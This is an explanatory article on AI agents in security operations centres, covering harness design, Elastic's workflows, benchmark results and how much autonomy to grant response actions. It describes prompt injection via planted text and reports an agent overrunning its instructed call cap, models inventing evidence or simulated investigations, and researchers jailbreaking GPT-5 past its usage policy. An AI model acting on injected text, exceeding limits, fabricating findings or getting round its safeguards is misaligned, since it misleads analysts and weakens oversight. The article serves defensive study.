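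The model then proposes isolating LT-0417, citing the password-copying program and the open connection. The evidence is strong, though it doesn't rule out an authorised penetration test that nobody mentioned to the SOC. The proposal is also incomplete, because isolating the laptop would still leave the intruder with the warehouse computer, the contractor's account and probably Dana's password.

An agent also needs to stop at the right point. Elastic told one of its forensics agents to aim for 5 to 10 rounds, with a "hard cap" of 12, but it regularly made 14 to 19 calls to the model because there was always one more thing to check. Elastic replaced the cap with a list of three steps and an instruction to give a verdict after the third, and the agent then made only 7 to 9 calls. However, an agent that follows such a list may skip a step that an unusual case needs. If the list for remote logins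 had covered only the laptop, the agent would not have checked the warehouse computer.

### Memory, verdict and report

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time. This makes long investigations expensive. In Elastic's measurements, the average input per call ranged from about 10,000 tokens for agents with a narrow task to about 36,000 for those with a broad set of tools.

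A conversation may also grow too long for the model to read. The first CyberGuardian kept only the most recent part once the text passed 4,096 tokens, which could have discarded the original alert in Dana's case. Paduraru and colleagues' second version keeps the last five messages and condenses everything older into a paragraph. This is better, but the paragraph might mention "several failed logins" and omit the address they came from.

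An agent can also draw on past investigations. Before Elastic's agents reach a verdict, they receive the cases that the same rule produced over the last 30 days, with the analysts' reasons for closing them and any notes on where the AI went wrong. This helps with rules that keep raising the same false alarms. But if 48 of the last 50 alerts were harmless, the model may dismiss the next one before examining it, and an attack that an analyst closed by mistake can lead it to dismiss similar attacks.

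The verdict has to be in a form that software can act on. Elastic's first triage agent must begin its answer with a line in which it labels the alert a true or false positive, rates the activity as malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign, and gives its confidence as high or low. Code reads that line and routes the alert accordingly. The fixed format leaves the model little room to express doubt, and its "high confidence" label is not evidence of accuracy unless somebody has measured how often verdicts with that label are correct.

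The report explains the verdict to a person. In Cognitive SOC, a system that Nie and colleagues reviewed, one agent turns the evidence into an account of the incident with citations and leaves the response to an analyst. In a later Elastic design, the investigating agent lists the searches it ran. Having the harness produce this list from its own records would be safer, because a model may leave out a search or describe one it never ran.

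### Why Elastic puts a workflow in charge

Dana's case went to one agent with many tools. Designers can also divide the work among several agents with separate roles, or use a workflow that calls a model only where judgement is needed. Elastic combines these layouts. The figures below come from Elastic, which sells the software involved.

A workflow receives every alert. For alerts from cloud services and other sources that record an internet address, Elastic runs up to 16 database queries to check whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. One query looks for a recent low-risk login from the same address through Okta, a login service. If it finds one, the workflow closes the alert without sending it to a model.

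Elastic gives two main reasons for using a query instead of a model to close false alarms that engineers already know how to recognise. A query uses no tokens, which matters to a team that handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. It is also as predictable and readable as a playbook, whereas a model may produce false information, follow planted instructions or reason differently on a second run.

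The argument is sound, but a query can give the same wrong answer every time. Elastic's published Okta query checks the address and the time but not whether the same person made both logins. An attacker using a hijacked computer in a busy office would share an address with many legitimate users. Elastic limits this risk by letting its engineers choose which checks apply to each detection rule, so a SOC that copies the design needs to choose them carefully.

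The workflow then adds information from more than 20 sources and passes the alert to the first triage agent. If the agent classifies the alert as a false positive with high confidence, the workflow closes it with no person involved, typically within a minute of its arrival. All other alerts become cases, which the workflow sends to specialist agents for areas such as Windows or macOS. A final agent reads their findings and writes the verdict for an analyst.

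A workflow, rather than an agent, directs all this, again for cost and consistency. An agent would have to run a model to decide where to send each alert, and might send two identical alerts to different places.

### One agent or several?

Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* compares this design with a single agent that has 14 "skills", written methods that it loads when needed. Investigating a Windows alert cost $0.69 with the specialists and $3.42 with the single agent, about five times as much. (The 5.7 in Elastic's headline is the ratio of tokens.) Almost all the agents in both designs ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model.

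A smaller test used four macOS alerts that each needed only one skill. The specialist agent, which had its method written into its instructions, made 4 calls to the model on average, compared with 12 for the single agent. The single agent used more than half of its calls to deliberate without running a search. The specialist traced where the suspicious program came from in all four cases, while the single agent skipped that step in two.

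Jewitt warns that these samples are small, and the results cover cost and thoroughness rather than whether the verdicts were correct. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of having several agents, because the specialist had exact instructions for its task. Elastic's experience with the three-step list suggests that better instructions alone can halve the number of calls. A single agent with equally precise instructions for common alerts might close much of the gap.

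The single agent is easier to build and extend, because adding a new area takes one new skill. Jewitt also considers it the better choice when an analyst is leading the investigation and may change direction halfway through. Dana's case is closer to that than to a routine alert. The investigation moved from a laptop to a warehouse computer and then to a contractor's account, and a specialist in laptops might not have followed it past the laptop.

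Separate roles can also limit what each agent can do. Elastic's later design runs three agents in a fixed order. The Pattern Finder compares the alert with past cases, the Investigator runs searches and reaches a verdict, and the Summarizer writes it up. Only the Investigator has tools. An attacker who plants text in a file name therefore can't make the Pattern Finder run a search, but might still get a false statement into its notes. Elastic overstates the protection when it says that withholding tools from the Pattern Finder ensures that injected text cannot override its behaviour. The Investigator reads the notes and could use its tools to act on a false statement, whether it came from an attacker or an ordinary mistake.

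Elastic reports that this design raised the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 92% without a change of model, and credits the extra context, including the investigation guides, staff records and past cases. At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries because reading one took longer than investigating the case. Elastic counted a verdict as correct if it matched the analyst's reason for closing the case. Analysts could see the AI's verdict first, and Elastic had given them a Slack button that closes the case and marks the AI as correct, so some of the agreement may come from analysts accepting verdicts they would not have reached themselves.

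### Where a specialised model fits

In CyberGuardian, a single specialised model at the core interpreted the request, chose the tools and wrote the answer. The team at the University of Bucharest tuned this model, Meta's small Llama 2-Chat-7B, on security papers and video transcripts, then on 50 examples of tool calls. Plug-ins handled database searches, charts, email and running Python code, so an organisation could add or replace tools without rebuilding the system. The team also used specialist models for particular jobs, with Code Llama writing code and Llama Guard, another small model, available to screen conversations for unsafe content.

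Paduraru and colleagues tested it on a simulated attack that flooded a smart-home network with traffic. The 23 participants, most of them new to security, had to recognise the attack, find the addresses behind it and get the assistant to write code that blocked them. Seventeen succeeded at the first attempt, and the average time was 37 minutes. The team noticed that small models struggled with long contexts, sometimes just repeating the text, and recommended breaking tasks into small steps.

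CyberGuardian 2 moved to Llama 3.1-8B, with twice as much security material and further training on preferred answers. Paduraru and colleagues had GPT-4 compare its answers to 100 security questions with those of untuned Llama models. GPT-4 preferred the original model of the same size in only 29% of cases, but preferred one about nine times as large in 61%. GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4, had helped produce the training answers, so the comparison may favour the tuned model. In the new user test, 65 of 83 participants (78%) solved their task at the first attempt, compared with 74% in 2024, but the tasks were different. Neither study had a group working without the assistant, so the results show that people could use the system but not that it improved their work.

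A specialised model can instead be one component beside a general planner. In Dana's case, a general model could direct the investigation and send the suspicious command from the laptop to a model trained on attack techniques, which would return a label from a fixed list. A small model's weakness at multi-step reasoning then matters less, because it never has to plan. The planner might still treat a wrong label as a fact, so the harness should give it the original command too.

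Sharma and Mehta propose using a small model by default and calling a large one only when necessary. Software called a router sends each request to a small model suited to the task. If the answer is in the wrong format or the model's uncertainty is too high, a checking step tries to repair the answer. If that fails, the large model takes over. They expect this to be much cheaper, but still favour large models for difficult synthesis and for safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions, and an attack can easily involve both. The checking step also relies on the small model being uncertain when it is wrong, so it would miss confident mistakes. For a SOC, routing looks safer for extracting addresses from an alert than for deciding whether to close it.

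### Separating the proposal from the action

In the laptop example, as with any tool call, the model only outputs a request to isolate the laptop, and separate software controls whether that happens. That software can therefore enforce limits whatever the model writes.

Elastic's "hard cap" of 12 rounds shows the difference between an instruction and an enforced limit. The cap was written in the agent's instructions, and the agent exceeded it. A harness that counted the calls and refused the thirteenth would have stopped the agent regardless of the model's reasoning. Enforced limits also work when an attacker has influenced the model. Suppose text planted on Dana's laptop leads the model to request isolation of the company's mail server. If the isolation tool accepts only staff laptops, the request fails even if nobody has detected the attack.

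Elastic's *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response* describes this arrangement as a "brain" and "hands". For example, an analyst asks the agent to isolate the computer involved in a ransomware alert. The agent identifies the computer and calls a workflow prewritten by engineers, which sends the isolation command and logs it, so the model can't invent its own command. The agent tells the analyst what it is about to do, but Elastic does not mention any check that stops the workflow from running until the analyst agrees. If the workflow waits only when the model chooses to wait, this safeguard is no more reliable than the cap of 12 rounds.

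A general-purpose tool can undo the separation. CyberGuardian's Python tool accepts code, and a format check can confirm only that the input is code. That code could search a table or block half the company at the firewall, depending on what the tool can access. CyberGuardian 2 lets an organisation restrict which users may run code, but this doesn't limit what the code does. A tool that can only block one address at a time is less convenient but much easier to control.

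The executing software can enforce only what code can test. It can confirm that LT-0417 is a staff laptop and belongs to the current case, but not that an intruder is using it. If the agent wrongly decided that one was, its action would still pass every permission check, so it also needs caps on its actions and a way to undo them.

### What 100 papers describe

Research papers rarely describe limits of this sort. Nie and colleagues, whose review appeared in August 2026, searched for peer-reviewed work published between January 2023 and March 2026. Their keyword search found 108 candidates, of which they kept 48. Following citations in both directions expanded the pool to 144, and they kept the 100 papers that used an agent built on a language model for a security task. They excluded preprints and papers shorter than four pages.

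The designs have much in common. In 91 papers the system has components with distinct jobs, and in 88 the model both plans and acts. They differ more in the number of agents, with a single agent in 54 papers and a group in 46. Only 7 papers include a fine-tuned model, so specialisation is much less common in this research than the attention to security models might suggest.

Safeguards are scarcer:

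| Feature | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Isolated environment for running risky programs | 17 |
| Layer that enforces rules on the agent | 13 |
| Human review of findings | 12 |
| Connection to SIEM or SOAR software | 6 |
| Checkpoint where a person approves or guides a key decision | 4 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents "whose authority is bounded or whose behavior is auditable". To bound an agent's authority, something outside the model would have to enforce the limits. Its behaviour would be auditable if someone could later reconstruct what it read, requested and changed, and check whether the evidence supported its decision. An agent may reach the right verdict after searching records it was not authorised to read, so a successful result does not establish either property.

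The counts support a slightly weaker claim. Nie and colleagues recorded only what each paper explicitly describes, so a system counts as having no approval step if its paper doesn't mention one. Their search terms included "penetration testing", "exploit" and "fuzzing" but not "alert triage" or "incident response", so SOCs are probably underrepresented, although following citations would have corrected some of this. They also excluded preprints and company accounts, which left out systems such as Elastic's. Many research prototypes run only in a laboratory, where an approval step would serve little purpose.

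Even the count of 13 rule-enforcing layers may be too high, because it includes Agent Security Bench, which tests attacks and defences on agents rather than protecting a working agent. A SOC that adapts a published design will therefore probably have to build most of the limits and record-keeping itself.

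## How often are these agents right?

Accuracy depends heavily on the task. The best models in published tests score about 80% on exercises for junior analysts, but only about 60% when they have to trace an attack through dozens of log tables. One model that was tested on sorting real attacks from false alarms missed between 3% and 70% of the attacks, depending on the harness around it. Even an agent that scores well can leave a SOC with mostly false alarms, because real attacks are such a small share of alerts.

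### Tracing an attack

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on logs from eight staged attacks on a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. The logs fill 57 database tables. For each of 589 questions, the agent starts with an alert and a few related details, such as an account name, and has to find something further along the attack, such as an address the attacker used later. It has 25 steps to query the database and starts without knowing how the tables are laid out.

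A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit for clues that lead towards the right one: 0.4 for the last clue before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, followed by GPT‑5.1 with 0.582. Opus's average includes partial credit, so it answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. GPT‑4o, a model from 18 months earlier, scored 0.293, so progress has been quick, and newer models would probably do better.

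The agents got a lot of help from alerts that other software had already raised. In a separate comparison using GPT‑4o, the score was 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 when the researchers removed the alerts. It rose to 0.459 with the alerts alone, partly because the team wrote the questions from the alert tables. An agent may therefore be weakest against attacks a SOC's detection rules miss.

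*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts. The agent uses forensic tools on a Linux computer to examine evidence such as network recordings and suspicious files, and answers 229 questions in all. The platforms' questions often gave away part of the answer. For example, one asked for the address behind a port scan, which revealed that a scan had taken place, so the team rewrote it to ask first whether there was any evidence of a scan.

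Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.7% of the questions in an average incident correctly, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT‑5 averaged 80.7% and got every answer right in 5. An incident has about nine questions, and an early mistake can make later answers wrong. If the agent fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network recording, it can't answer questions about what the PDF did. GPT‑5 also ran into its developer's usage policy, and the researchers used a jailbreak to get it through every incident. A SOC should not plan on using one.

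Neither test shows how often an agent would wrongly accuse someone, because all of these investigations concern real attacks. A test would also need to include harmless alerts to measure that.

### Sorting real attacks from false alarms

Tsegai and colleagues used replayed network activity with 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agent receives one alert, searches the SIEM for more information, and then closes or escalates the alert.

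The team ran GPT‑4.1 in five common designs. The simplest makes up to three searches and then decides, and it missed 40.4% of the attacks. The other four used more computation and did worse. One chooses each search after reading the last result, and another takes a majority vote of three such investigations. The remaining two review their own verdicts, and one of them, which writes questions to check its verdict, missed 70.2%. Self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 right ones wrong in one design, and corrected 25 and made 132 wrong in the other.

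Empty search results were a large part of the problem. The step-by-step design closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search found something. None of the five designs checked whether the search had been wide enough.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to correct these habits. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A second agent receives the verdict and evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. A third agent either makes the final decision or orders another round of searches. Ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The system can close an alert only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search.

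With the same model and the same alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with under 2 cents for the simplest design. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the first agent investigates. In a smaller comparison with 54 attacks, that agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system. Adding the other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens.

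The impressive 3.1% mostly reflects one kind of attack. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for hidden pages or weak spots, which leaves many related records. AIDA missed all three alerts for service scanning and one of the two in which the attacker gained extra privileges. An intruder who quietly logs in with a stolen password, as in the case of Dana's laptop, would be a very different test. In a second set of recordings with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20, though that is a small sample.

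### Does a specialised model do better?

In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), a team from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested models with multiple-choice questions about two kinds of document that analysts read. The models scored between 23% and 34% on reports of what malware did in a test environment, and between 43% and 53% on reports about attackers and their methods. Models that reason at length before answering gained much less from doing so than they do in mathematics or coding, and the team suggests that they may need training on security reasoning in particular.

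The scores understate how much the models got right, because a question can have several right options and the model has to select all of them and nothing else. A model that finds three of four signs of ransomware scores the same as one that finds none. Random guessing would score about 0.6% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the others. Deason and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as accuracy in a real SOC. The models had no tools, and the tests did not include Foundation-Sec-8B or other models built for security.

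Small specialised models may have trouble reading the evidence. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) tested such models on the questions about attackers but left out the malware half because the reports were too long. Those reports run to 128,000 tokens, or about 32,000 when shortened, and the models had been trained on at most 8,000 at a time. Even Elastic's narrowest agents read more than 8,000 tokens in an average call.

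Wu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained GPT‑4o further on investigation questions from six of their eight attacks, then ran it and the original model in the same agent. The average score rose only from 0.293 to 0.298. On the two attacks left out of the training, the score fell from 0.293 to 0.241 on one and from 0.364 to 0.091 on the other. The second drop amounts to about three fewer correct answers, because that attack had only 11 questions. Still, the results are not encouraging for a SOC that hopes to train a model on its past incidents and use it on new ones. However, this was one preliminary attempt that trained on specific investigations, and broader security training like Cisco's could turn out differently.

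The choice of starting model probably matters more. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with several downloadable general models, and Qwen3.5 9B caught 50 of 54 attacks with one false alarm, the same as GPT‑4.1. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size that Cisco specialised to make Foundation-Sec, caught 5. Security training would have to make up a very large gap before Foundation-Sec could compete in this role. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the much larger GPT-OSS-120B caught only 33.

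### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks, and its agent flags 95% of the real attacks and correctly clears 98% of the harmless alerts. On average, the agent will flag 47.5 real attacks and 199 harmless alerts (2% of 9,950), so only about 19% of its 246.5 flags will be right.

In general, if *p* is the share of alerts that are real, *r* the share of real attacks that the agent catches, and *f* the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly flags, then

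$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

*r* and *f* measure the agent's skill, but the result also depends on *p*, which researchers choose when they assemble a test. The table shows how the same imaginary agent would perform on 10,000 alerts at four different shares of real attacks.

| Share of alerts that are real | Real attacks flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Flags that are right |
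|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, as in the separate triage test of Jajodia and colleagues | 3,870 | 119 | 97% |
| 18%, as in the main test of Tsegai and colleagues | 1,714 | 164 | 91% |
| 6%, as in their second test | 563 | 188 | 75% |
| 0.5%, as in the example | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |

AIDA's escalations would also be right less often in the example SOC. On the main test, 95% of the alerts it escalated were real attacks. With the same error rates, it would escalate about 48 real attacks and 117 harmless alerts there, so 29% of its escalations would be right. The 0.5% attack rate is only an illustration, but Tsegai and colleagues note that confirmed compromises are a negligible fraction of the tens of thousands of alerts that analysts process each day.

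Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The agent in the example judges about 98% of the 10,000 alerts correctly, but a program that closed every alert without reading it would be correct on about 99.5%. The simplest design in Tsegai and colleagues' study was correct about 93% of the time but missed two in five attacks.

Whether 19% is good enough depends on what happens after the agent flags an alert. If it passes its flags to analysts, that would help them greatly, because they would have about 247 alerts to examine instead of 10,000, with nearly all the attacks among them. But if the agent isolates a computer each time it flags an alert, about four in five isolations will cut off a computer that no one has attacked. For even half of its isolations to be right, the agent would have to clear 99.5% of the harmless alerts instead of 98%, which means raising about a quarter as many false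 alarms.

### What a live SOC can measure

Results from live SOCs are often rates of agreement with analysts, such as the 92% Elastic reports for its own agents. Such a rate alone doesn't show how many attacks an agent missed. In the example SOC, a program that closes every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.5% of the time.

Missed attacks are hard to count because nobody looks at the alerts after the agent closes them. The agent in the example closes about 9,750 alerts, of which 2.5 are real attacks. Analysts checking closed alerts at random would have to review about 3,900 on average to find one real attack. They would also need to reach their own verdict before seeing the agent's. It is quicker to stage attacks whose details the SOC already knows and count how many the agent catches, although staged attacks may be easier to recognise than real ones.

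A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what share of real attacks the agent caught, what share of harmless alerts it cleared, what share of the alerts were real, and who decided which ones were. Without all of these, "95% accurate" could describe an excellent agent or a useless one. Deason and colleagues expect that organisations will still want test sets made from their own data.

### Errors with different consequences

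Four of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues studied had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one, even though wrongly closing an alert means missing an attack, which is usually the most serious error. With its stricter rule for closing alerts, AIDA reversed this pattern, averaging 2.8 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.9 before escalating one.

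A false accusation happens when an agent mistakes ordinary activity for an attack. One alert in the recordings was about a user who had logged in to her mail seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. AIDA's first agent judged this too fast for a person and flagged a possible attack. The second agent pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. The third agent closed the alert, but an agent working alone could have disabled her account.

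An agent can correctly detect an attack and still name the wrong account or computer. Wu and colleagues' scores largely measure whether the agent names the right one, because the answer to a question is typically a particular account, address or other identifier. They accepted an answer that named two accounts when only one was correct, and the security experts they consulted thought this fair because such an answer narrows the search. That makes sense if an analyst reads the answer, but an agent that disabled both accounts would lock out somebody uninvolved.

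Jajodia and colleagues found that some models made up answers or described a simulated investigation instead of carrying out a real one. This was among the three main causes of failure for OpenAI's o3-mini and two of the Llama models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT‑5. Invented evidence is a problem even when the verdict is right, because an analyst may rely on it when working out what else the attacker reached. AIDA's second agent checks the claims behind each proposed verdict against the record of actual searches, which should catch the cruder inventions.

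### Is the agent's confidence worth anything?

A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. There is reason to doubt that agents are calibrated by default. *Secure Use of Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Decision Support* (Ollila, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews earlier research, explains that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones, which teaches models to sound sure whether or not they are. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that smaller models such as GPT‑4o-mini submitted answers quickly and were often wrong, while the stronger o4-mini submitted less often and scored higher.

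AIDA's first agent was 95% confident that the seven mail logins were an attack. The second agent's challenge scores, which range from 0 to 1, were more informative. It gave at least 0.8 to all 31 proposals that the third agent overturned, all of which had wrongly reported an attack. But it gave 0.2 or less to every other proposal, including all 19 whose final verdicts were wrong. A SOC that sent only strongly challenged verdicts to an analyst would have missed all 19 of those errors.

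A well-calibrated confidence figure can become misleading when the agent moves to a different SOC. Suppose 18% of one SOC's alerts are real, and the agent is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence in an attack. If it draws the same conclusions from the same evidence in a SOC where only 0.5% of alerts are real, those verdicts will be right about 30% of the time. A SOC therefore has to check the figures on its own alerts, and again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the detection rules.

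### Mistakes that repeat

If an agent's errors were independent, a second opinion would remove most of them. Some errors are partly random. Jajodia and colleagues ran each of two models three times on the same tasks, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The results still varied, because one different command early on could change the rest of an investigation.

Many errors are systematic. The five designs in Tsegai and colleagues' study missed 54% of attacks on average. If their misses had been independent, at most about 10 of the 225 attacks would have escaped all five, but 26 did, and 20 of those came from the same kind of website scan. A SOC that escalated whatever any of the five flagged would have caught the other 199 attacks, but with 143 false alarms. Some mistakes may be unavoidable when an agent has only the logs to go on. Three of AIDA's seven misses involved log lines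 identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number.

Asking the same model again does little to fix this. The majority verdict from three investigations still missed 54.2% of the attacks. Wu and colleagues raised GPT‑4o's score from 0.354 to 0.563 by allowing it up to three attempts, but their test used known answers, which a SOC doesn't have, to reveal wrong attempts and keep the best one.

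Repeated errors matter most when the agent can act. The 199 false flags in the example could be spread over weeks, leaving analysts a few to deal with each day. They could also arrive in one night, if a new backup program does something on 199 servers that the agent mistakes for data theft. The error rate would be the same, but an agent that isolates whatever it flags would then disconnect all 199 servers before morning.

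## Which defensive actions should the agent take without approval?

An agent should act without approval when a mistaken action would do less harm than an attacker could do while a person decides. It can usually isolate one office laptop on its own, but should usually ask before isolating the server that takes customers' orders, even if it has equally good evidence of an attack.

### Ranking the actions

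In an interview with IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac of Dariel suggests basing an agent's autonomy on the consequences of its actions. He would let it gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval. He would require approval more often for actions that are harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what, and would prohibit some actions entirely. He also warns that early detection achieves very little if the response has to wait for approval.

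ReliaQuest, which sells security automation, says attackers take 18 minutes on average to start moving from the first computer to others. It reports that one ransomware group did this in 6 minutes, and that another attacker finished encrypting files in 19 minutes. If these figures are even roughly right, an approval that takes half an hour will often come too late.

The table rates eight common actions by reversibility, reach and the harm caused by delay, starting with those that least need approval. The ratings are judgements about a typical office network, and some would differ for a hospital or factory.

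| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Cost of delay | Without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Nothing to undo, unless private data leaks | Usually none | High, because every investigation depends on it | Yes, for data relevant to the case |
| Isolating a staff laptop | Yes, in minutes | One person | High if the attacker is active | Yes |
| Blocking a domain | Yes, in minutes | Everyone who uses the site | High during phishing or data theft | Yes, for known malicious sites with no ordinary users |
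| Deleting mail | Yes from quarantine, perhaps never after permanent deletion | One mailbox or thousands | High until staff have read it | Quarantine only |
| Disabling an account | Yes, but not the work missed meanwhile | One person and anyone relying on them | High if the attacker is logged in | Ordinary staff accounts only |
| Closing an alert | Yes, but probably nobody will look | Whatever the missed attack reaches | Low | Only for well-tested types of alert |
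| Changing a firewall rule | Usually, unless the change locks out the administrators | One address or the whole network | Varies | Only short blocks of single addresses |
| Isolating a production server | Yes, but not the lost business | Everyone who uses the service | Very high during ransomware | Rarely |

Even reading carries some risk. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that sending unedited logs to another company's model can leak private data. The agent should be free to read whatever the case needs, which is rarely everything the SOC holds.

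Some actions move up or down the table depending on the target. Blocking a domain that criminals registered yesterday affects almost nobody else. But if the criminals put a fake login page on a popular file-sharing service, blocking the service's domain would cut off everyone who keeps documents there.

A rule that allows any reversible action would be too loose. The research system *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) has such a rule: when it operates autonomously, it can cut off a live session but can't wipe data or destroy a credential without a person's authorisation. It also simulates the network, partly to avoid quarantining the only working DNS server, which computers need to find each other by name. That quarantine is reversible, so the rule alone would allow it, but much of the network would stop working until someone reversed it.

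### Closing an alert

When an agent wrongly closes an alert, the attacker carries on and nobody complains. An analyst could reopen the alert with a click, but has no reason to. By contrast, an employee whose laptop loses its connection will call the help desk within minutes.

Closing an alert is also not very urgent, because an open alert only takes up an analyst's time. Suppose a check costs $20 and a missed attack costs $100,000. Closing an alert without a check is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The imaginary agent that catches 95% of attacks closes about 9,750 of its 10,000 alerts, including 2.5 real attacks on average, or about one in 3,900. It would save $195,000 of analysts' time but miss attacks that cost $250,000.

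That calculation leaves out the attacks that analysts miss. Many SOCs also couldn't read all 9,750 alerts, and the agent does extra harm by closing an alert only if an analyst would have read it and recognised the attack.

People who work in SOCs seem to recognise this. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. They described worrying more about missed attacks as they delegated more to a model, whereas the traditional complaint is false alarms. Most preferred models to assist with triage rather than automate it.

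A sensible compromise is to let the agent close only the types of alert for which the SOC has measured how often the agent misses attacks, for instance by staging some. For other types, the agent can recommend closure but leave the alert open. Leaving these alerts open also makes prompt injection less useful to an attacker, because text that persuades the agent to dismiss an attack would not be enough to close the alert.

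### Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

An organisation needs to write these decisions down somewhere. Lenny Zeltser, known for the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, proposes a table for this called the Security Autonomy Matrix. As he explains in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, it has one row for each security workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Within each workflow, he divides the agent's actions into five classes:

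| Class | Example | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching mailboxes | Expose data, though it changes nothing |
| Write | Disabling an account | Cause harm until someone reverses it |
| Send | Emailing a customer | Reach people outside the team, with no way to unsend it |
| Spend | Using paid cloud services | Exhaust a budget before anyone notices |
| Delete | Purging a message | Destroy something permanently |

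Each class gets its own autonomy level:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action, and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the AI carries out each action after a person approves it.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- **Independent:** the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

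Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because from there on the agent can act without a person approving each action.

For a workflow that removes phishing mail, the security leader might let the agent read mailboxes at the Independent level and move messages to quarantine at the Conditional level, with a limit of 50 mailboxes per incident. Permanent deletion would stay at Supervised. The row would also name the person who answers for the agent's actions, such as the head of email security, and give a date when the permission expires unless that person renews it. Without such a date, a permission granted for a two-week trial could easily last for years.

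The row also lists events that should prompt an early review of the decision. Zeltser's example is an agent removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model is another such event, because the agent was granted autonomy based on its performance with the old model.

The matrix also gives people a reason to make actions easier to undo. Zeltser suggests quarantining suspected phishing messages instead of deleting them, so that an administrator can restore any that the agent removed by mistake. The agent can then handle routine removals without approval.

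### Where the five classes fall short

The classes suit email well, because deleting a message is riskier than reading it. They are less helpful when actions in the same class carry very different risks. Isolating a computer counts as Write, whether it is a spare laptop or the server that takes orders. A SOC that set Write to Conditional for its whole network, without further limits, would authorise the agent to isolate either one.

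A hospital account is a harder case still. Suppose an agent notices a login to a doctor's account from an unfamiliar country and disables the account. An administrator can enable it again in a minute, but it takes twenty minutes to reach one. During that time the doctor, who is on a night shift in intensive care, can't check a patient's allergies or order a drug. Restoring her access won't undo any harm to the patient. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that accidentally locking an account is "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day. That may be true of most office accounts, but it isn't true of this doctor's account.

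In ITWeb's *Cyber Insight urges businesses to test what happens*, the security company Cyber Insight imagines suspicious activity on an account that approves supplier payments, shortly before a payment run. Disabling the account could delay legitimate payments, but leaving it active could let a thief approve fraudulent ones. The accounts that are most disruptive to disable are often the ones attackers most want, so a simple list of accounts the agent may not disable without approval would also shield some intruders.

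Sending a message can also do harm, because an intruder may read it. In the case of Dana's laptop, if the agent emailed her to ask whether she had logged in at 02:14, an intruder with access to her mailbox would learn that the SOC had noticed the login. An analyst should phone her instead.

Besides using the classes, Zeltser advises leaders to weigh how far a mistake could reach against how fast someone can reverse it, and to require approval for actions that nobody can undo before the damage spreads. Under this rule, disabling the doctor's account needs approval because the harm could begin at once. The hospital could give clinical accounts a separate row, where ending a suspicious session is Conditional and disabling the account is Supervised.

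But the rule compares an action's reach only with how quickly it can be reversed. It doesn't account for the harm an attacker does while the request for approval is pending.

### When acting is better than waiting

A simple calculation can include that harm. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the harm the attacker does while the agent waits for approval, and *C* the harm the action does if there is no attack.

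If the agent acts at once, it causes a loss only when there is no attack, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, the loss occurs only when the attack is real, so the expected loss is *p* × *D*. Acting at once is better when

$$(1-p)\,C < p\,D, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, while waiting for approval lets an attacker do $5,000 of damage. Isolating the laptop immediately then has the lower expected cost if the probability of a real attack is above 200 ÷ 5,200, or about 4%. If wrongly isolating a production server costs $500,000 in lost sales and delay costs $50,000, the threshold is about 91%. With these illustrative figures, an agent that has the same evidence in both cases might reasonably isolate the laptop but ask before isolating the server.

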